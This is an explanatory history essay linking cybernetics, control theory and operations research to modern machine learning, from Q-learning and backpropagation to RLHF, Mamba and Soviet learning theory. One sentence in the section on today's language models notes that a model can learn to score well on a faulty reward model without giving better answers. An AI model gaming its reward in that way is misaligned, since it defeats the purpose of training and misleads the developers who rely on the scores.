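The critic used each prediction to correct the one before it, a method now called temporal-difference learning. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) credited its earliest use to Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next. Samuel was at the Dartmouth meeting, so reinforcement learning also descends from artificial intelligence.

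Dynamic programming entered explicitly with Christopher Watkins, who introduced Q-learning in a 1989 Cambridge thesis and presented it as a step-by-step form of Bellman's method. A Q-learning program stores an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each action it makes this correction:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of next state − old estimate)

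The value of the next state is the estimate for the best action available there. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the discount 0.9, the reward −1 and the next state's value 10. The target is then −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and an old estimate of 0 rises to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If the same step is repeated, the estimate rises to 1.52. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and the target, like a steering gear with a gain of 0.1.

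The machine-repair example from the previous section shows how Q-learning relates to Bellman's method. A good machine was worth 65.9 and a worn one 58.3, and calculating those values with Bellman's method required knowing that a good machine had an even chance of wearing out. Q-learning doesn't need that probability. Its target is 69.3 when the machine stays good and 62.4 when it wears out. If both happen equally often, the targets average 65.9, so small corrections keep the estimate close to Bellman's value. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its learning rate suitably.

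Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) had already discussed Q-learning at the American Control Conference, presenting reinforcement learning as a simple, direct approach to adaptive optimal control. "Direct" means that the controller learns what to do without first building a model of the system. Q-learning doesn't do everything Feldbaum wanted from dual control, because it usually explores by choosing a random action now and then, without working out whether the information gained would justify the action.

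Control engineers also reinterpreted the earlier work. *Adaptation and Learning* (Larsson, 1993), an essay for a course on adaptive control at Lund, used the language of automatic control to describe Samuel's program, BOXES and a neural network that played backgammon. The essay shows that control theory and machine learning had matching mathematics but had grown far enough apart for a student to need to translate between them.

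Sutton and Barto (2018) dedicated the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, to Klopf's memory. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery announced that they had won the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning.

### Backpropagation and the flight path

Around 1960 engineers wanted to calculate the best path for an aircraft or rocket. A flight has many stages, and an early command affects everything after it. In 1960 Henry Kelley of Grumman Aircraft published a method for improving all the commands together, and Arthur Bryson of Harvard published one in 1961. In 1962 Stuart Dreyfus of RAND, who worked with Bellman, showed how to derive such a method using only the chain rule of calculus.

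Two stages are enough to see how it works. Suppose the starting state is 2, and each stage multiplies the state by an adjustable setting. The settings are 3 and 0.5, so the state becomes 6 and then 3. The target is 5, and the cost is the square of the miss, (3 − 5)² = 4. The method works backwards from the end:

| Calculation | Meaning for a flight path | Meaning for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
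| 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 | How the cost depends on the final state | Error signal at the output |
| −4 × 6 = −24 | How the cost depends on the second command | Slope for the second weight |
| −4 × 0.5 = −2 | How the cost depends on the middle state | Error signal passed back to the middle unit |
| −2 × 2 = −4 | How the cost depends on the first command | Slope for the first weight |

Moving each setting against its slope by a hundredth of that slope changes the settings to 3.04 and 0.74. The final state becomes about 4.5, and the cost falls from 4 to 0.25. Changing one setting at a time and rerunning the whole chain would also give the slopes, but a million settings would require a million runs. The backward calculation gets all the slopes with about as much computation as a few runs.

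The backward calculation is the same in both uses, but some details differ. The units of a network usually pass their sums through a smooth curve, so each backward step also multiplies by the slope of that curve. A set of commands has to suit only one flight, but a network's weights have to suit all its training examples, so the trainer averages the slopes it calculates over many of them.

Paul Werbos came closest to joining these traditions. He had published an article on intelligence in the Belgian journal *Cybernetica* in 1968, and was a student of Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who had applied Wiener's ideas to government. He wanted networks that could approximate Bellman's values. By his own account, this goal came from dynamic programming, but he later traced the backward flow of error signals to Sigmund Freud's idea of psychic energy, not to Kelley and Bryson's gradient method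 for flight paths.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not draw on the control work. Their 1986 paper in *Nature* cites Rosenblatt, Minsky and Papert, and Yann Le Cun's independent version of the method, but not Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus or Werbos. In a longer chapter they called their method the "generalized delta rule", after the delta rule, or Widrow–Hoff rule, so the documented influence on their work is Adaline. Le Cun rederived backpropagation using the tools of optimal control in 1988, and Dreyfus published a comparison with the Kelley–Bryson method in 1990, but by then backpropagation was already widely used.

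A formula from operations research also reappears in network training. Adam, a popular training method, keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so a weight with tiny slopes still moves at a useful speed. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* identifies these averages as exponential smoothing, which forecasters used in the 1950s, and criticises other reviews and well-known textbooks for overlooking this. The formula is Brown's, but that doesn't show that Adam's designers got it from forecasters.

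### Did Wiener's agenda win?

In 2018 the machine learning researcher Michael Jordan argued that Wiener's "intellectual agenda" had come to dominate the field under the name McCarthy gave it. His essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, excerpted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, describes Wiener's vision as closely tied to operations research, statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, and McCarthy's as tied to logic. Jordan expected the dominance of Wiener's agenda to be temporary.

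Part of the link between cybernetics and modern machine learning is well supported. Modern machine learning relies much more on numerical feedback and statistics than on hand-written logic. Widrow and Hoff connected their learning rule with Wiener's theory of prediction, and Barto and Sutton worked on a project with ties to both Wiener and McCulloch.

But Jordan's argument depends heavily on his list of fields. If Wiener's agenda includes everything closely tied to it, then a success in any of the five fields counts as a success for Wiener. Control theory and operations research had their own founders and methods. Bellman, not Wiener, developed dynamic programming, on which Q-learning depends, and Soviet researchers at a Moscow institute for control developed a statistical theory of learning.

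The claim also leaves out what artificial intelligence contributed under its own name, such as Samuel's learning method and the practice of programming general-purpose computers instead of building special machines. Symbolic programs are also still in use. Nosrati and colleagues describe language models that call other programs to do calculations and that search the web. Much of these models' ability also comes from their scale. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a much larger model could do many tasks with little task-specific training, which neither Wiener nor McCarthy had planned for.

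Wiener's questions about living things did not become the main concern of machine learning. He and Rosenblueth measured a cat's reflex to find out whether nerves obey the theory of feedback, but most people who train language models are not trying to answer questions of that kind.

### Feedback in today's language models

Reinforcement learning is the clearest cybernetic inheritance in current language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train a reward model on people's judgements, and finally use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation and the 1991 paper on Q-learning, published an early version of the algorithms commonly used for the last step in 1992.

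Nosrati and colleagues interpret the procedure as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This describes training reasonably well, but once developers release the model with fixed weights, nothing corrects it until they collect more feedback and train it again. The loop also controls only what it measures, so a model can learn to score well on a faulty reward model without giving better answers, much as some of Layzell's evolved circuits earned their scores by picking up radio signals.

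Some researchers control a model while it runs by changing its activations, the numbers it calculates internally. Suppose they find a combination of activations that measures hostility, and its value is 8 when they want at most 2. Subtracting the same fixed amount from that value for every answer would be control without feedback. Measuring the excess of 6 and removing half of it would be a feedback loop with a gain of 0.5. Nosrati and colleagues want such methods to make language models as trustworthy as electromechanical systems. Engineers can give guarantees about an autopilot because they have equations for the aircraft, and its compass is much more reliable than a measure of hostility.

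State-space models, such as Mamba, have a documented debt to control theory, because Mamba's designers cite Kalman. Such a model reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running state:

new state = a × old state + b × new input

If *a* is 0.9, the effect of a word fades to 35 per cent after ten more words, just as the blame for a push did in the pole-balancer. If *a* is 1.1, the effect grows nearly 14,000-fold after a hundred words, so the designers need the stability conditions that control engineers use. A control engineer usually gets *a* and *b* from the physics of the system, whereas Mamba learns its settings by backpropagation and varies some of them with the input, so that it can retain information about one word and ignore another.

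Feedback can also arise without anyone designing it, when a model's predictions change the world it learns from. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the delay on a road, and some drivers avoid the road because of the forecast. The actual delay is then 60 minutes minus half the forecast, and the service uses it as the next day's forecast. If the first forecast is 36 minutes, the next three are 42, 39 and 40.5, and the forecasts settle at 40. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 100 minutes minus one and a half times the forecast, the same first forecast is followed by 46, 31, 53.5 and 19.75, and the swings keep growing. In the two cases, the forecasts' distances from 40 follow the same patterns as the errors of the ship's steering gear with gains of 1.5 and 2.5.

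Rodemann and Bailie (2026), in *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data*, see the study of such effects as part of a revival of Wiener's ideas about stability and feedback. They analyse a related loop, in which a model influences its own training data. In self-training, for example, a model labels new examples, adds those it is most confident about to its training set, and learns from the enlarged set, so a mistaken label can reinforce itself.

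Rodemann and Bailie calculate an upper limit on how far the training data can have drifted from the real population by adding two distances, one between the population and the original sample, and one between that sample and the altered training set. A developer can use this limit to stop the process before the possible error gets too large. The limit is cautious because it doesn't account for changes that happen to bring the data closer to the population, and it is too pessimistic when the new labels are correct.

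## What became of cybernetics as a field?

In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Anderson published their pole-balancing system in a journal with "Cybernetics" in its title. The journal belonged to a large society of engineers, and its contributors rarely used the word in the titles of their papers. The American Society for Cybernetics, which was devoted to the subject, was much smaller and usually had fewer than 400 members.

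### Two societies

People who had been meeting every month in Washington to discuss cybernetics founded the American Society for Cybernetics in August 1964. Umpleby's *ASC History* lists John Ford of the CIA, Paul Henshaw of the Atomic Energy Commission and Douglas Knight of IBM among the society's first directors. McCulloch became its first elected president, and Bigelow spoke at the inaugural dinner.

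In *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States*, Umpleby (2008) thinks the American Society for Cybernetics owed more to the Cold War than to the Macy meetings, which had ended eleven years before it was founded. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, and some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap" would follow the supposed missile gap. A grant from the National Science Foundation helped the society start a journal.

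The officers soon quarrelled with the journal's publisher and lost the arbitration. The publisher continued the journal without them, printing mainly engineering papers while the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences. A rival association started in Philadelphia, and nobody held a cybernetics conference in the United States between 1974 and 1980. The two associations merged in 1979. In 1987 the members decided to concentrate on "second-order cybernetics", von Foerster's term for a cybernetics that includes the observer in the system under study. Europeans took a strong interest in the idea, but the society shrank to about a hundred members.

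Engineers organised separately, within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society (2015) dates the first organisational meeting of its Systems Science and Cybernetics Group to January 1965. In October 1970 the group merged with another that studied how people work with machines. According to Palmer, Sage and colleagues (1992), in *The IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society*, both groups formed because existing IEEE journals preferred mathematical papers on control theory to work on people and technology. Operations researchers also published in the cybernetics group's journal, whose early issues included papers by Ackoff and by Howard, who had written on Markov decision processes.

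| Society | Date | Members |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Cybernetics | Most years | Fewer than 400 |
| American Society for Cybernetics | After 1987 | About 100 |
| IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society | 1990 | 4,819 |
| IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society | 2001 | 4,438 |
| IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society | 2015 | 3,967 |

The engineers' society lost members slowly, but the IEEE grew by almost a third between 1990 and 2001, so the society's share of IEEE members fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent. These figures do not show how many members were interested in cybernetics. In a second history with the same main title, Palmer, Sage and colleagues (2003) report that 43 per cent of members also belonged to the IEEE's computer society, a quarter to its robotics society and nearly as many to its control society.

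Palmer and colleagues counted the words in the titles of 237 of the journal's papers from 1990 to early 1992. "System" or "systems" appeared 60 times, "robot" 27 times and "cybernetic" once. In 237 titles from 2000 and 2001, "fuzzy" appeared 41 times, up from 7, mostly because of fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be partly true. The five past and present presidents who wrote the 2003 history suggested that "computational intelligence" might describe the work better than "cybernetics".

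Authors can, however, stop using the word "cybernetics" and still work on the subject. The title of the pole-balancing paper mentions "neuronlike adaptive elements" and "learning control" but not cybernetics, although the work has one of the best-documented links to Wiener and McCulloch. The society's committees changed in a similar way. In 1971 it had one on the foundation of cybernetics. By 2002 that committee was gone, and those grouped under "cybernetics" covered subjects such as machine learning, pattern recognition and expert systems. Members interested in robotics and neural networks had formed their own IEEE societies.

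Universities gave cybernetics little lasting support. Umpleby writes that American programmes usually closed when their founders retired or died, as von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois did. But the University of Reading in England taught cybernetics as a degree subject for decades, and the Australian National University opened a School of Cybernetics in 2021.

### Counting the word and counting the work

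Publication counts give conflicting dates for the field's peak. In the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, a graph of how often "cybernetics" appears in Google Books peaks before 1970 and then declines. But *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* describes a search of Web of Science, a database of scholarly papers, that found 7,962 papers on cybernetics by April 2020 and 8,991 by August 2022. The yearly number kept rising overall, but it peaked in 2007 among computer science papers.

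Both results can be right, because a word's frequency in books is a share and the other figure is a total. If a database adds a million papers in one year, 100 of them on cybernetics, and three million in a later year, 200 of them on cybernetics, the count doubles but the share falls by a third.

Neither search measures research on adaptive machines. The Web of Science search leaves out McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper, which appeared before Wiener named the field. It also covers more than a hundred subject categories, including 229 papers in philosophy and 27 in religion. Asked about the discrepancy for the review, Bengio replied that the later surge had little to do with neural networks.

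In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared the two approaches to machine intelligence, which they called connectionist (neural networks) and symbolic. In February 2018 they collected papers from Web of Science by searching for terms used in each approach rather than for "cybernetics". Terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 connectionist papers, and terms such as "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp" returned 65,522 symbolic papers. They then compared how many publications the papers in each set cited, period by period from 1935 to 2005.

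| Period | Approach with more cited publications |
|---|---|
| Early cybernetics, to about 1960 | Connectionist |
| Mid-1960s to early 1990s | Symbolic |
| From the mid-1990s | Connectionist |

The first change fits Newell's dating of the split, but the graph is weaker evidence of what scientists thought at the time. It starts in 1935, decades before anyone wrote about expert systems or deep learning, so its early years must consist of old publications that later authors cited. A paper that everyone ignored in 1958 can count towards the connectionist side because someone cited it in 2017. The graph also shows only the ratio between the two sides, so one side can rise on it without growing.

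Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 authors whom papers mentioning "artificial intelligence" cited most, linking those who often appeared in the same reference lists. A clustering program divided them into two groups, one with McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, and the other with Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun. The first group also includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a fierce critic of symbolic AI, so authors in the same group did not necessarily agree.

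Cardon and colleagues conclude that today's neural networks revive the spirit of cybernetic machines. Symbolic programmers put both a simplified world and the goal inside the program, whereas a network gets its examples and errors from outside. This description fits the perceptron well but the homeostat less well, because Ashby wired its goal, keeping each magnet near the centre, into the machine. The citation figures trace only one subject within cybernetics, not the whole field, because neither set of search terms included "cybernetics".

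### The Soviet umbrella

In the Soviet Union, cybernetics went from being officially condemned to being officially supported within about seven years. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, quotes a 1954 philosophical dictionary that called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" for turning workers into extensions of machines. Peters found no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign against cybernetics, and thinks it was motivated more by hostility to America than by anything in Wiener's theory.

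The Soviet rehabilitation of cybernetics began with Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer who found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret library in 1952. He wrote a defence of the subject with two mathematicians, Aleksei Lyapunov and Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev's work on the atomic bomb gave the article authority. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov to give public lectures first, and a leading philosophy journal published the article in 1955. Its main example was the computer, whereas Wiener's had been the servomechanism. The Russian word *kibernetika* is still nearly a synonym for the study of computing.

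The field then grew far broader than Wiener's. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) describes how researchers whose subjects had suffered under Stalin adopted the new name for protection. Genetics became "biological cybernetics", structural linguistics became "cybernetic linguistics", and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics". A council of the Academy of Sciences oversaw these fields, and in 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism.

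Soviet economists who worked on optimal planning therefore counted as cyberneticians, while Americans with similar methods called themselves operations researchers. Kenneth Arrow, who served on a panel that advised President Kennedy on the Soviet threat, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was only the operations research that American corporations were already doing.

The most ambitious plan was for a national computer network to manage the economy. Its chief promoter was Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev from 1962 and wanted a "paperless" administration, according to Napolitano's *Ukraine* (2021). The network would have linked a centre in Moscow to regional centres and local terminals. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026), named after the project's Russian initials, also describes a vision of a future town whose residents would book theatre and train tickets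 through one service and pay without cash. P2P Foundation's *OGAS* dates the project's start to 1962 and the refusal of its funding to 1970.

CIA analysts mistook such plans for achievements, and in 1966 counted 350 computer centres that might join the network. But the Moscow institute responsible for computerised planning received its first computer only in 1967, and had to install it in a local high school. Its first "network" consisted of two computers. When its economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share a military network, the ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for, and that neither side would get any if they cooperated.

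According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of his later book, Peters blames the failure on unregulated competition among institutions and officials. The ministry's reply is a good example. Baltic Worlds puts more weight on officials who stood to lose power if computers made economic decisions. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on a flaw in feedback theory. The lack of computers would have made the plan very difficult in any case. Gerovitch (2002) argues in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* that Soviet cybernetics began as a movement to reform science and society but had become a "shallow fashionable trend" by the end of the 1960s.

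### Learning machines in Kiev and Moscow

Two pieces of Soviet research from these years matter more to machine learning than the network does. Alexey Ivakhnenko, at the institute in Kiev, built many-layered networks before anyone in the West could train them well. He and Valentin Lapa described the approach in a 1965 book on "cybernetic predicting devices", and in 1971 he published an eight-layer network in the first volume of the IEEE's journal on systems, man and cybernetics.

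Suppose the task is to predict a river's level from ten measurements. These make 45 pairs, and for each pair, x and y, the method fits a formula:

prediction = a + bx + cy + dxy + ex² + fy²

It chooses the six constants that give the least squared error on part of the data. It then tests all 45 formulas on data held back from the fitting, keeps perhaps the best ten, and uses their predictions as the ten inputs to the next layer. It stops adding layers when the error on the held-back data no longer falls.

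Each layer doubles the highest power in the formula, so three layers can reach the eighth power. Fitting a general eighth-power formula in ten variables directly would require finding 43,758 constants at once. Ivakhnenko's method finds at most six at a time and sets the network's depth automatically.

One of these units can learn exclusive-or, which a one-layer perceptron cannot. If A and B are 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one, A + B − 2AB equals 1 only when exactly one lamp is lit. But the method cannot learn to tell whether an odd number of three lamps are lit. Each first-layer unit takes input from only two lamps, and the answer always depends on the third, so the unit's best prediction is always ½ and the second layer receives nothing useful. Like Ashby's parallel search, the method needs partial success to build on. Backpropagation can solve the problem because it adjusts all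 the layers together to reduce the final error.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent neural network researcher, credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with the first deep networks that learned successfully. Being first did not necessarily make them influential, however, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams did not cite them in their 1986 *Nature* paper.

At the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis studied whether a machine that has learned its training examples will do well on new ones, a question that Rosenblatt's convergence theorem leaves open. If a machine is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, even random ones, then its fitting the right ones is no evidence that it will do well on new examples.

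Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured this flexibility by counting the ways a machine can label a set of examples. Suppose each example is a point on a sheet of paper, and the machine draws a straight line and labels the points on one side "yes" and the rest "no". This machine is a perceptron with two inputs. If no three points lie on one line, it can label n points in n² − n + 2 ways.

| Points | Ways a straight line can label them | All possible ways |
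|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 9,902 | About 10³⁰ |

For the four states of two lamps, the two labellings the machine cannot produce are exclusive-or and its opposite. The largest number of points that a machine can label in every possible way is now called its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is 3 here. As the number of points grows beyond this, the share of possible labellings that the machine can produce becomes tiny, so a machine that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck.

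Their 1971 theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let m(n) be the number of ways the machine can label n points. The chance that any of its possible rules has an error rate on N training examples that differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most

4 × m(2N) × e^(−ε²N/8)

For the straight line and a difference of 10 percentage points, the limit is about 9 per cent with 20,000 examples and less than one in a million with 30,000. The guarantee holds whatever process produces the examples, provided they are independent, but it is very cautious. Widrow and Hoff's formula suggests that about 30 examples would bring the same machine's average squared error within 10 per cent of the best possible. Their formula estimates typical performance, whereas the Moscow theorem covers the worst case.

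Vapnik brought this work to the United States when he joined Bell Labs around 1990. There he helped develop support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin and were among the leading methods of machine learning for more than a decade. The theory does little to explain why today's largest networks, which can fit even random labels, still often do well on new examples.

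### Why did the Western field shrink?

In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), Kline emphasises that cyberneticians held competing ideas of what their science was. In 1969 the president of the International Association of Cybernetics complained that the more people talked about cybernetics, the less they agreed on a definition. The meanings in use ranged from automation to a philosophy that explained the mysteries of life. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had attended the Macy meetings, had hoped they would lead to real interdisciplinary research. She told the American society's first conference that "the whole thing fragmented" instead.

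These statements prove that there was disagreement, but not what effect it had. Artificial intelligence is an awkward comparison because it may have flourished without an agreed definition. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and began as a marketing label. But artificial intelligence had a shared tool in the programmable computer, and shared problems such as chess and theorem-proving. Cyberneticians had no equivalent that suited both Ashby's magnets and Mead's anthropology.

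Pickering stresses that cybernetics lacked an academic home, drawing mostly on the careers of British cyberneticians. Ashby worked in a mental hospital, Beer in a steel company and Pask in his own business, so they had few ways to train successors. Umpleby's account of American programmes that ended with their founders fits this, though a department may also close because its subject has stopped attracting students. An academic home may be necessary, but it was clearly not enough in the Soviet Union, where cybernetics had an institute, a national council and the Party's approval and still lost its direction.

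Funding also mattered. Cardon and colleagues cite a 1982 study, which found that researchers at MIT, Carnegie and Stanford received 75 per cent of the money that ARPA and the air force spent on artificial intelligence between 1964 and 1974. This is strong evidence about who could hire students and buy computer time, but weaker evidence about why the funders chose these researchers.

According to Baltic Worlds, politics was part of the reason cybernetics declined. The FBI watched Wiener, who refused military work after Hiroshima, and alarm over Soviet cybernetics then made the word suspect. Von Foerster recalled that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could", through neglect rather than a ban, though the closure of his own laboratory may have coloured his memory. But the same alarm also helped create the American Society for Cybernetics and its journal, and the armed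 forces funded von Foerster's work through most of the 1960s. Simon, who took part in Kennedy's panel, joked that artificial intelligence would have had all the funding it could use if the panel had called the Soviet programme dangerous.

Others think that cybernetics disappeared because it succeeded. In Umpleby's scheme, the work of Turing and von Neumann became computer science and artificial intelligence, Wiener's became part of electrical engineering, McCulloch's became second-order cybernetics, and Bateson and Mead's continued in the social sciences. The IEEE society offers the best institutional support for this view, since specialists in robotics and neural networks met on its committees before they left. But the society's own presidents wrote the history that calls it an "incubator".

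David Mindell's history *Between Human and Machine* (2002) undermines the second of Umpleby's lines. Mindell uses company, laboratory and navy records to show that engineers had a mature practice of feedback control before Wiener wrote about it. Control engineering therefore had no reason to decline when cybernetics did, although it took its theory of prediction from Wiener. Turing's 1936 work on computation also came too early to descend from cybernetics.

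Some later work that resembles cybernetics does not descend from it. Umpleby notes that researchers on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute rarely refer to cybernetics, although they study self-organisation, as von Foerster's circle did. He blames the lack of university programmes in cybernetics, which left scientists to reinvent ideas they had never learned.
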